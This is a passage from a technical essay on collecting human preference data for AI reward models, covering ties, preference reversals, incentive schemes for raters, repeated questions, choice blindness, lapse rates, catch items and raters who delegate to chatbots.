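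With a tie button, she picks T 50% of the time and S 12% of the time in either order. The log-odds of picking T are 0, so D − δ = 0. The log-odds of picking S are −2, so D + δ = 2. The two equations give D = 1 and δ = 1, the true values. This requires keeping the ties. If the developer discarded them, the estimated gap would be ln(0.50/0.12), or about 1.43, because the ties are the cases in which T's advantage was hardest to see. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero, as Wang and colleagues did, could inflate gaps in a similar way.

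García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana support their model with data from people who judged the timing of a click and a flash. When people had to say which came first, the click seemed to need a delay to feel simultaneous with the flash. When the same people could answer "synchronous", the delay mostly vanished. For an observer whose results they show in detail, the same perception of timing fits both sets of answers, and only the boundaries and the handling of ties differ. This is good evidence that forced answers can create an apparent perceptual effect. But the boundaries moved when the answer options changed, so a developer can't carry δ over from one questionnaire to another.

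The boundaries also differ between people, which seems to explain much of the disagreement between raters of AI output. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six people compared 120 pairs of AI answers and could call a tie. The analysis left out one rater who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one rater called a tie and the other picked an answer. When two raters both picked an answer, their agreement averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement across all judgments, including ties, was 0.47 on a similar scale.

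One rater may call a tie where another with the same preference picks an answer. If D is 1 for both, a rater with δ = 0.3 will call a tie 12% of the time and one with δ = 1.5 will do so 55% of the time. A developer who treats every such disagreement as a difference in preference will therefore overestimate how much people's preferences differ. A rater may also call a tie to avoid reading the answers. If she often does so when one of the answers contains a planted mistake, the developer has reason to doubt her other ties.

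### Scores, comparisons and sets of answers

Scoring answers one at a time and comparing them directly should produce the same ranking if both measure D. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement on AI answers and found that they disagreed about 60% of the time, for human and AI annotators alike. Ties probably account for part of this, since coarse scales produce many equal scores, but the human annotators also seem to have looked for different things in the two tasks. They favoured information-dense answers when scoring, but cared more about accuracy when comparing. T might therefore score well alone but lose to S if S makes an error in T noticeable.

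Best-worst choice still asks raters to compare answers, but it gets more information from each question. A rater who names the best and worst of four answers settles the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered. The analyst has to assume that she judges "best" and "worst" by the same standard, but she might choose the best answer for its explanation and the worst for one glaring mistake.

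Many AI developers collect judgements on several answers at once and then split them into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, whose developers asked for full rankings and turned each into every possible pair. This treats one decision as several independent ones. Suppose one of four answers is better than each of the others by one unit of noise. In the logistic random utility model, the rater names it best 48% of the time, but multiplying its chances of winning three separate comparisons gives 0.73³, or 39%. Tang and Feng trained three language models directly on the best answer or the top few answers from each set, and these outperformed models trained with competing methods. The paper did not test best-worst choice, so its result is better evidence for keeping a set together than for asking for the worst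 answer.

### Prices that contradict choices

Unlike choices, prices seem to give utility differences in units that mean something outside the model, but preference reversals like those of the Las Vegas gamblers are a problem for this method. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) had earlier reported the same pattern in three experiments with students. Each pair of bets had a safer bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4, and a long shot of similar average value, such as a 33% chance of winning $16. Students first chose between the bets and later priced each one separately. The percentages below were calculated from the published proportions.

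| Students | Price they gave | Payment | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets. Selling prices in the first experiment fit this account, with students pricing the safer bets 7 cents below their average value and the long shots $3.56 above it. Asking for buying prices instead removed the overpricing. The lopsided reversals then became less common, but reversals in the other direction increased.

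A tie button would not have removed these reversals, because the students who reversed were not indifferent between the bets when they chose. In the first experiment, students also rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. Those who picked the safer bet and then priced the long shot higher gave an average rating of 3.10, against 3.06 for those whose prices agreed with their choices.

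Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, also tested whether reversals occurred because people had too little reason to answer carefully. When participants' pay depended on their decisions, reversals became more common. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the form of the answer and randomness in choice. This explanation fits the table above, since noise can produce reversals in either direction but would not, on its own, favour the long shot so heavily.

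Similarly, if a developer asked users how much they would pay for each kind of answer, users might put a high price on long, impressive answers but then choose short ones.

### Making honest answers pay

Grether and Plott's concern about motives remains reasonable even though motives did not explain the reversals. A question is incentive compatible if the person does best by answering truthfully. Choice questions are easy to make incentive compatible, because the experimenter only has to give her the option she picks.

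If experimenters pay for every choice in a long session, a participant may become bolder after winning $50, or may mix safe and risky bets to even out her winnings. Experimenters therefore often draw one choice at random at the end and pay only for that one. Any question might be the one that counts, so she has a reason to answer each as if it were the only one. But this weakens her incentive on each question. In a session of 100 questions, picking an option worth $5 less to her costs her only 5 cents on average.

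To elicit prices, economists use a mechanism that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. The person names the lowest price at which she would sell an object, and a random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least her price, she sells the object for the amount offered, not the price she named. Otherwise she keeps it.

Suppose a baker owns a recipe book that is worth $3 to her, and the offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6. If she asks for $4 and the offer is $3.50, she keeps a book worth $3 instead of getting $3.50. If she asks for $2 and the offer is $2.50, she sells the book for less than it is worth. Asking for $3 avoids both mistakes. On average she ends up with $3.75 in value if she asks for $3 and about $3.67 if she asks for $2 or $4, so an error of a dollar costs her only about 8 cents.

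People often fail to see why answering honestly is in their interest under this mechanism. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) used it to ask people their selling price for a card they had been given, which the experimenters would buy back for $2. The right answer was $2 whatever their tastes, but most people named a different price. Many seemed to think they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale, and so asked for more. An analyst who did not know the card's value would have mistaken their confusion for a preference.

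Explaining the rules at length does not reliably solve this. In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic coached each student individually, argued that an honest price served him best, and ran up to 12 practice rounds. When students chose the safer bet, they still priced the long shot higher more than half the time. One student, interviewed by Lichtenstein, chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He priced the safer bet at 400 each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. At the last of those prices, he would have refused 450 points for the long shot, even though he would have sold the bet he preferred for 400.

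Some economists objected that the mechanism itself might cause the reversals. Random offers and random payment make every answer part of a larger gamble. A person who understands the rules perfectly might then still name a misleading price, if their preference between two bets changes when both become part of the same larger gamble. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude in *The causes of preference reversal* that such preferences cannot adequately explain the reversals.

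Rewards may also change how noisy the answers are. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) models a person who needs effort to tell similar cases apart. When the stakes rise, she makes more effort, and her psychometric function becomes steeper. This is a theoretical result, but if raters behave this way, s depends partly on their pay. A developer who pools data from two pay schemes should then estimate s separately for each.

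### What is left for AI raters

A hired rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question about baking bread won't use either one. Her choice has no consequence for her that random payment or a price mechanism could use as an incentive. A chat user who asked the question herself has more at stake, but she has usually read both answers before she picks one, so she can use the advice in one even if she picks the other.

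An assistant can give a user a reason to answer truthfully by asking about its own future behaviour and then following her reply. For example, it could ask whether she wants long or short answers for the rest of the week. A system that collects many such choices could carry out one of them at random, as experimenters do. Both approaches work only for features that carry over from one answer to the next, such as length or tone, and only if the user believes that the system will do what it offered.

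A company can pay hired raters for catching planted mistakes. This rewards careful reading but not honest reports of taste, because the company has no correct answers to check those reports against. It may be tempted to pay raters for agreeing with one another instead.

Suppose a rater earns a bonus of 10 cents when her pick matches that of another rater drawn at random, and let p be the probability that the other rater picks T. Picking T earns her 10p cents on average, and picking S earns her 10(1 − p). Neither amount depends on her own D. If she prefers S but believes that 70% of raters pick T, she expects 7 cents from picking T and 3 from picking S, so she maximises her expected bonus by picking what she thinks the majority will pick.

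Her preference can still affect her answer as evidence about the other raters. If she knows nothing else about them, her own liking for S may be her best evidence that they like S too, and paying for agreement then does no harm. But raters soon learn more about each other from the guidelines and from which of their past picks earned the bonus.

The damage would be hard to see in the data, because agreement between raters, the usual measure of data quality, would improve. If 70% of raters prefer T and everyone answers honestly, two randomly drawn raters agree 58% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit returns a gap of 0.85. If the other 30% switch to T for the bonus, agreement rises to 100%, the fitted gap grows without limit, and the company has no record that some people wanted short answers. Raters could also earn every bonus without reading anything, by all picking the longer answer. The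 bonus would also discourage raters from reporting ties. Casu and colleagues' annotators called a tie on 23% of pairs, so a rater who found two answers equal would usually earn more by guessing which one the others would pick.

Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way around this. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer, and the scheme pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. People who prefer S tend to predict more picks of S than other people do, so S can be more common than predicted, and earn more, even when most people pick T. Honesty is each person's best strategy only if the others are honest too, and the scheme is harder to explain than the price mechanism that so many people misunderstand. A flat fee for questions of taste, with bonuses only for catching planted mistakes, is easier to understand and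 gives the rater no reason to misreport what she likes.

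## Repeating questions to test whether a preference is stable

A rater with no reason to misreport may still answer a question differently from one day to the next. The most direct way to find out is to ask her twice.

### From agreement to a choice probability

Suppose the rater picks T over S with probability p each time, and her second answer does not depend on her first. She picks T twice with probability p² and S twice with probability (1 − p)², so the probability that her two answers agree is

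A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½ [1 + √(2A − 1)]

where p now means the probability of picking whichever answer she favours. At the 68% agreement reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the square root is 0.6 and p is 0.8. Someone who picks at random still agrees with herself half the time, so 50% is the figure that indicates no preference.

Participants in that study agreed with themselves more often when they had first called a reply "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better". The formula converts the two agreement rates into choice probabilities of 0.85 and 0.71, which correspond to utility differences of about 1.7 and 0.9 units of noise. On these estimates, the utility difference is about twice as large for "much better" as for "slightly better", but with only 46 and 29 repeats this could be due to chance. The researchers tested their reward model only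 on "much better" judgements, so its accuracy of 72.8% applies to clear preferences and would probably be lower on close ones.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every pair. Suppose a rater is certain about half of her pairs and picks at random on the rest. She agrees with herself on 75% of repeats, so the formula gives a p of 0.85, although her actual p is 1 for half of the pairs and 0.5 for the others. Repeating each pair more times would reveal the difference. With four answers per pair, she would choose each option twice on 19% of pairs, compared with 9% for a rater whose p was 0.85 on every pair.

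### Number, spacing and order

Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and in a different session if possible. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is only enough to tell very steady raters from random ones. If a rater agrees with herself on 14 of 20 repeats, her p could plausibly be from 0.5 to 0.92. If she agrees on 70 of 100, the range narrows to 0.73–0.87. In their costing example, each rater judges 2,000 items, so repeating 5% of them gives 100 repeats per rater and adds 5% to the budget.

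The gap matters because a rater who remembers her first answer may simply give it again. If she does this on a share m of the repeats, agreement rises to

m + (1 − m)[p² + (1 − p)²]

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.25, agreement is 76%, compared with 68% without memory, and the formula overestimates p at 0.86. A rater who picks at random but remembers half of her answers reaches 75% agreement, and so appears to have a strong preference.

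Showing T and S in the same order both times hides any effect of position. The earlier rater, who picks T 80% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, agrees with herself on 68% of repeats in the same order but only 32% in reverse order. Noise alone can't push agreement below 50%, so position must be affecting her answers. Repeating some pairs in the same order and others in reverse order lets a developer measure both noise and the effect of position.

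Qiu, Hu and colleagues (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, 2026) had annotators rate how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Repeats showed the two responses in reverse order, at least 12 items later. Annotators gave the same rating on 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on whether they were judging overall similarity, form or meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Some of this consistency may come from memory, since 12 items is a short gap. Reversing the order was also a mild test, because similarity does not depend on which response is on the left.

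An assistant talking with one user can rarely repeat a question. For example, once a baker has read two answers about how to rescue her dough and has rescued it, she no longer faces the original choice between them. The assistant can repeat only questions that stay relevant, such as whether she likes long answers, and her preference may have changed by then.

### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people who completed at least three sessions of choosing which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. To stop participants from recognising the repeats, the researchers shuffled which side each patient appeared on and the order of the patients' features. Participants went against their own more frequent choice about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the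 patients' advantages were more evenly balanced.

These percentages measure how often a person departs from her favourite, while the 32% in the chatbot study measures how often two answers disagree. A person who departs from her favourite 20% of the time has a p of 0.8, so two of her answers disagree 32% of the time. By this calculation, the harder kidney choices were about as noisy as the judgements of chatbot replies.

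Some of the changes may not have been noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Many participants also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. As the researchers point out, choices alone don't show which, and a developer would want to keep the later answers only if participants had worked out what mattered most to them.

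*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) raises the same problem for people who label social influence techniques in texts. Annotators agreed only moderately with their own earlier labels, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But annotators who learned from the work would be expected to change some of their labels.

The direction in which labels change can help distinguish noise from a change in the person's standard. Noise should change labels in both directions about equally often, while a new standard should change most of them in one direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled passages from research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each, and gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of the repeats. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The other changed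 two to "annoying" and none away from it, too few to distinguish noise from a new standard. But the second annotator's overall rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Because the items came in random order, the rise probably reflects a change in standard that the repeats were too few to detect.

### Non-attitudes in AI training data

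A person may also answer differently because she never had a view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy questions months apart, many of their later answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. He concluded that these answers were non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to repeat items, so the researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had dealt with. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in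 PluriHarms (35.7%). In the most striking case, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same chatbot reply to "Hello", which was "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

These percentages are weaker evidence of missing preferences than they seem. The researchers chose 15 points because that was about one standard deviation of the score differences. If the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however steady the raters are.

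The PRISM pairs also mix comparisons of identical replies with comparisons of different ones. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that participants saw replies from up to four models to their opening prompt, so the same prompt often came with different replies, which people should score differently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that about 55% of a much larger pool of PRISM pairs were inconsistent, and that the rate hardly changed as the prompts became more alike. This suggests that differences between the replies produced most of the inconsistency.

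The strictest comparison left 44 pairs in which the same model had given the same reply to the same prompt. Some of these may not be repeats on separate occasions, because PRISM showed two replies from the same model at once after the opening turn, and identical replies may have appeared side by side. A rater may also have scored a greeting relative to whatever else was on the screen. But neither explanation easily accounts for a greeting whose scores range from 10 to 100, and a slip on one occasion is at least as likely as the lack of a preference.

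Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as misreading, and one as a real but unsettled view. These shares can't show how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases had already been selected for inconsistency using the 15-point test. The researchers also based their classifications partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. This criterion made it almost certain that the 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk would all be classified as non-attitudes, as they were.

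In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers say four of those pairs are not equivalent. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details the school keeps. The researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful, and people rated it 23 points higher on average. Yet the 35.7% figure includes differences of that size as inconsistencies. In the three equivalent pairs, which give a fairer estimate, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. Wording may account for some of these differences.

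The study found that less consistent raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Keeping only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If less consistent raters really are more lenient, treating all raters alike would make an AI system more permissive than people with settled views would want.

But the measure of consistency doesn't use repeats. It divides the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random sets of her scores. A rater who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme would therefore look inconsistent. The ends of the scale could also create part of the link between strictness and consistency. If a strict rater finds every prompt in a theme so harmful that she gives them all 100, her scores cannot vary, while a more lenient rater's scores near the middle can move in both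 directions. Dividing by overall variance does not remove this effect, since the strict rater may still give harmless prompts low scores. Repeating the same prompts, especially ones that both raters place near the middle, would show whether strict raters are really steadier.

### Swapped choices that went unnoticed

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. This effect is called choice blindness, and earlier experiments with photographs of faces found it at a similar rate.

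Participants who did not object to a swap may still have had a real preference. To object, a participant has to read the page, remember what she chose, decide that the page is wrong rather than her memory, and be willing to say so. Someone with a real preference can fail at any of these steps. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

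The explanations also suggest that participants often remembered something of the reply they had originally picked. In 34.5% of the swaps, they justified their choice with features of that reply, though the other was in front of them. In 21% they praised features of the substituted reply, and in 35.5% their explanation was too vague to match to either one. AI models did most of this sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain. Participants who praised the substitute may have had no preference, or a weak one that they had forgotten.

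Asking again later could distinguish these possibilities. If someone misses the swap but picks their original choice again a week later on 80% of such pairs, they have a preference and a poor memory. Wu did not run this test. It would also need unswapped pairs for comparison, because research on faces suggests that people can come to prefer what they believe they chose.

An ordinary rating platform records a person's click and never swaps it, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. The result is more relevant to systems that read a preference back to a person and ask for confirmation. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later and showed them their earlier statements of how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Broad wishes may well be that stable, but people might also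 have accepted a slightly altered statement. Asking participants to write a new statement before showing them the old one would be a stronger test, and an assistant that stores notes on its user's preferences could do the same.

### Training on wrong labels

Wu tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then training two small models on the result. In one model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved once about 16% of labels were wrong. In the other, it halved at 33%. Accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell much more slowly. With 30% of labels swapped, the first model's accuracy dropped by only 4.5 percentage points.

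The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this contrast. If raters pick T 73% of the time and 30% of labels are then swapped at random, T wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%, of the comparisons. The fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.37, but T still ranks first. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss that the estimated preferences have become much weaker.

Wrong labels did far more damage when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. This test is a better model of a consistent bias on close calls, such as always favouring the longer reply, than of response noise. People do waver most on close pairs, but wavering between equally good replies produces the wrong label about half the time, and the test reversed every close pair.

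### What to do with an unstable answer

A changed answer is a poor reason to discard a comparison, because discarding all such comparisons would also remove many weak preferences. Suppose a rater is equally likely to have a firm preference, a weak preference or no preference, and that she chooses a particular option with probability 0.95, 0.75 or 0.5 respectively each time she is asked. If her first two answers differ, the probability that she has no preference rises from 33% to 52%. If she answers four times and splits two and two, it is still only 63%.

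It is better to ask again before deciding. The following rule assumes that the four answers, once collected, include two in each order.

| Answers from one rater | What to do |
|---|---|
| The first two agree | Keep the pair and count it as one judgement |
| The first two differ | Re-ask twice on a later day |
| Three of the four agree | Down-weight by keeping all four answers at a quarter of the usual weight each |
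| Two and two, always favouring the same position | Keep all four at a quarter weight and correct for order |
| Two and two, with no such pattern | Improve one reply clearly and ask again; record a tie if she now favours it, and drop the pair if she doesn't |

If a rater picks one option three times out of four, and each answer has a weight of one quarter, a Bradley-Terry fit moves towards a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two options' scores. A single answer would push the gap up without limit. If a rater gives the same answer on 68 of 100 repeated questions, the method in the second row of the table adds 64 questions, two for each of the 32 answers that changed.

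Most pairs will never be repeated, so a developer has to judge their stability from repeated pairs of the same type. If repeated greetings produce agreement near 50% across many raters, the developer can drop greetings, or ask only whether the reply is acceptable, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

Some developers instead give less weight to all of a person's answers if that person answers repeated questions inconsistently. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants whose answers stay the same. This limits the influence of careless participants, but also of careful ones who find two actions about equally good. A lower weight is easier to justify when a participant's answers change on choices that nearly everyone else finds easy.

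## Estimating noise and lapses before estimating preferences

Repeated questions show how often a rater changes her answer but not why. She may have wavered because T and S are close, or she may have clicked without reading them. A developer needs to know which, because only wavering carries information about the size of D.

### The four parameters of the psychometric function

Researchers who study perception separate noise from lapses by giving the psychometric function four parameters. Wichmann and Hill (2001) write it as

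ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

where x is the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of a faint pattern, and ψ is the probability of a correct answer. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α and β set its position and steepness. The guess rate γ is the floor of the whole curve. An observer who has to say which of two displays contains the pattern will be right half the time by guessing, so γ is 0.5. The ceiling is 1 − λ, where λ is the share of wrong answers that remains even when the pattern is impossible to miss.

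The choice equation has the same form, with D in place of x. The order effect b shifts the curve sideways, and s sets its steepness. Both γ and λ equal L/2, so with 10% lapses the curve runs from 5% to 95%.

Choices in the middle of the curve reveal little about L. A rater who picks T 71% of the time may have a D of 0.89 and never lapse, or a D of 1 and lapse on 10% of occasions. An easy pair separates these two cases. Noise alone would almost never lead a rater to pick a page of random letters over an answer about bread, but a rater with L = 0.1 would pick the letters 5% of the time. Doubling a rater's error rate on such pairs gives L.

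*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide from the makers of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, shows that lapse rates are hard to estimate without easy items. It simulates 3,000 trials from an observer who never lapses but scores only 85% on even the easiest trials. Curves with λ at 0, 0.066 and 0.1 all fit her answers about equally well, so the data barely constrain her lapse rate. Her threshold and slope are also uncertain, because their estimates change with λ. The guide recommends spending some trials on stimuli so strong that any error is almost certainly a lapse.

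Estimating L for one rater takes many easy pairs. If she makes 5 errors on 100 of them, L could plausibly be from 4% to 22%. Palamedes Toolbox suggests analysing all observers together, so that each observer's estimate draws on the others' data. This suits bulk collection, where a developer has many raters and can give each one only a few easy pairs.

### What goes wrong when the fit leaves out lapses

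Wichmann and Hill illustrate the damage with an imaginary observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials and has made no errors in the easiest block. On the last trial she blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. If the analyst has fixed λ at zero, this one answer cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. If the analyst instead estimates λ from the data, the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

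The slope drops because maximum-likelihood fitting finds the curve that makes the data most probable. When the ceiling is 100%, an error on a very easy trial is almost impossible, and only flattening the whole curve can make it more probable. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same weakness. If a reward model scores two answers six units apart, a rater's choice of the higher-scoring one adds 0.002 to the loss, while an accidental click on the other adds 6.

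Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 datasets to find out how much this matters in ordinary experiments. They varied the number of trials from 120 to 960, the true lapse rate λ from 0 to 0.05, and the placement of the stimuli. They fitted each dataset with λ either fixed at zero or free to vary between 0 and 0.06. Fixing λ at zero made the estimated slope up to 30% too low. The bias was worst when the design included easy stimuli, on which an attentive observer would rarely be wrong. These stimuli also reveal the lapse rate, but including them helps only if the model has a lapse term.

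Collecting more trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. Letting λ vary essentially removed the bias with at least 480 trials, but 120 trials were too few for reliable estimates with some placements.

Fixing λ at a small positive number worked only when the true value was within about 0.01 of that number. Christiano and colleagues assumed a constant 10% error rate for their human judges, which corresponds to a λ of 0.05. If the same margin holds for preference data, their assumption would work well only for raters who lapse about 8–12% of the time.

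A preference model that leaves out lapses underestimates large utility differences much more than small ones. The table assumes a noise scale of 1, a 10% lapse rate and no order effect.

| True utility difference | How often the rater picks the better answer | Difference that a plain logistic fit returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 93% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 95% | 2.94 |

If a rater lapses 10% of the time, a true ratio of 4 between two differences is estimated as about 3. Doubling the larger difference from 4 to 8 barely changes its estimate, because the rater can pick the better answer at most 95% of the time, and the log-odds of 95% are 2.94.

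This compression can change which answer a developer thinks is better. Suppose that being correct makes an answer better by 4, and that a friendly tone, neat formatting, a good example and a short summary each make it better by 1. A correct answer with none of these extras is then as good as an incorrect answer with all four. But if the developer measures each feature in its own set of pairs and adds up the results, the extras come to 3.54 and correctness to 2.65, so the developer would conclude that the incorrect answer is better.

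### Catch items and the people who pass them

A catch item is a very easy question that a researcher mixes in with the real ones. Researchers usually use catch items to exclude inattentive people, but can also use them to estimate L. An item used to estimate L has to be easier than one might expect. If the better answer in a catch pair is better by three units of noise, a rater who never lapses still gets it wrong 5% of the time, and the developer would wrongly conclude that she lapses 10% of the time.

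The estimate also assumes that people lapse equally often on every kind of item. A rater who reads short replies but skims long ones will pass a catch item made of two short replies, so her estimated L will be too low for long replies. Catch items are safer if they are as long as the real ones and the decisive mistake is hidden in the middle.

Language models undermine catch items more thoroughly, because people can pass them without reading anything by having a chatbot answer. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 paid participants from Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes and flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text into every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. In the standard five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical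 Turk. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, but the gap is too large for a few misclassified people to explain.

All the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered the survey's comprehension check correctly, but only 67% of the flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the others. The flagged participants probably pasted chatbot text into the open-ended questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without help. The check therefore caught careless clicking, but it would miss anyone who gave the chatbot the whole survey. A rater comparing T and S only has to click, so if she let a chatbot make every choice, she would leave no pasted text to detect either.

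Other safeguards had mixed results. Excluding the fastest participants would not have removed the flagged ones, who if anything took longer than the rest. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29% gave poor answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions. Asking the shape of a red ball worked better, since 80% of flagged participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical" and most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". Participants could easily get around this test once they knew about it.

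Researchers disagree about how common the problem is, partly because they count different things. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues. They found signs that software had completed the survey in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which it has not released to outside researchers. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which Gordon co-wrote, distinguishes people who use a chatbot for help from AI agents that fill in surveys by themselves. Xu and Malkin mostly measured people using chatbots for help, so their 8% for Prolific is compatible with Gordon's figure.

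In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing answers generated by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed such answers.

In preference data, a rater who delegates to a chatbot looks like an ideal rater. She passes every catch item and often gives consistent answers when asked again, so the developer estimates a low L and a small s. But the D that the developer recovers is the chatbot's, and screening with catch items increases delegators' share of raters. Suppose 10 of 100 raters delegate everything and the other 90 lapse on 10% of occasions. If the developer keeps only raters who pass all of ten catch items, about 54 of the 90 remain along with all 10 delegators, so the delegators'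 share rises from 10% to 16%. The developer can avoid this increase by estimating L and building it into the model instead of excluding everyone who slips. Detecting the delegators would take different items, such as pairs on which most people are known to disagree with current chatbots.

### Why choices cannot show who cares more

Even after accounting for lapses, a developer can estimate only the ratio D/s from the choice equation, not D and s separately. A rater with D = 1 and s = 1 picks T 73% of the time, and so does a rater with D = 2 and s = 2, whose preference is twice as strong but whose judgments are twice as noisy. Repeating the question would not distinguish them, because both would give the same answer again equally often.

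Choice modellers call this the scale confound, and Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed in 1993 how to work around it. Suppose two raters compare answers that differ in accuracy and brevity, and an answer's utility is a weighted sum of the two. Fitting each rater separately gives these estimates.

| Rater | Estimated weight on accuracy | Estimated weight on brevity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 2 |
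| Beth | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Beth may care half as much as Anna about both features, or care just as much and judge twice as noisily. The fit divides both of her weights by the same noise scale s, which cancels out of their ratio, so in either case she would give up the same amount of brevity for a given gain in accuracy. Swait and Louviere's method plots one group's weights against another's. If the groups differ only in noise, the points fall on a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the ratio of their noise scales. Otherwise, the groups must also differ in taste.

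A developer can compare the ratios between one person's weights on different features, and can compare those ratios across people. If one of the features is a price, dividing the other weights by the weight on price expresses them in money. The size of a single estimated weight, or of the gap between two estimated values, means little outside the group and task it came from. If a reward model gives bigger gaps between answers about baking than between answers about tax, people may care more about the differences between baking answers, or raters may find those differences easier to judge.

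The confound also affects claims about how much people's tastes vary. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses the argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' weights arises because some consumers choose more randomly than others, and proposes a model in which both noise and tastes can vary. Davis, Burton and Kragt repeat a warning that such a model may still be unable to tell the two apart. If all of Beth's weights are half of Anna's, the difference can be attributed to taste or to noise only by assumption.

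Unlike scale, lapses also distort the ratios, for example by turning a ratio of 4 into 3. This is the main reason to estimate L first.

### Correcting a survey with one repeated question

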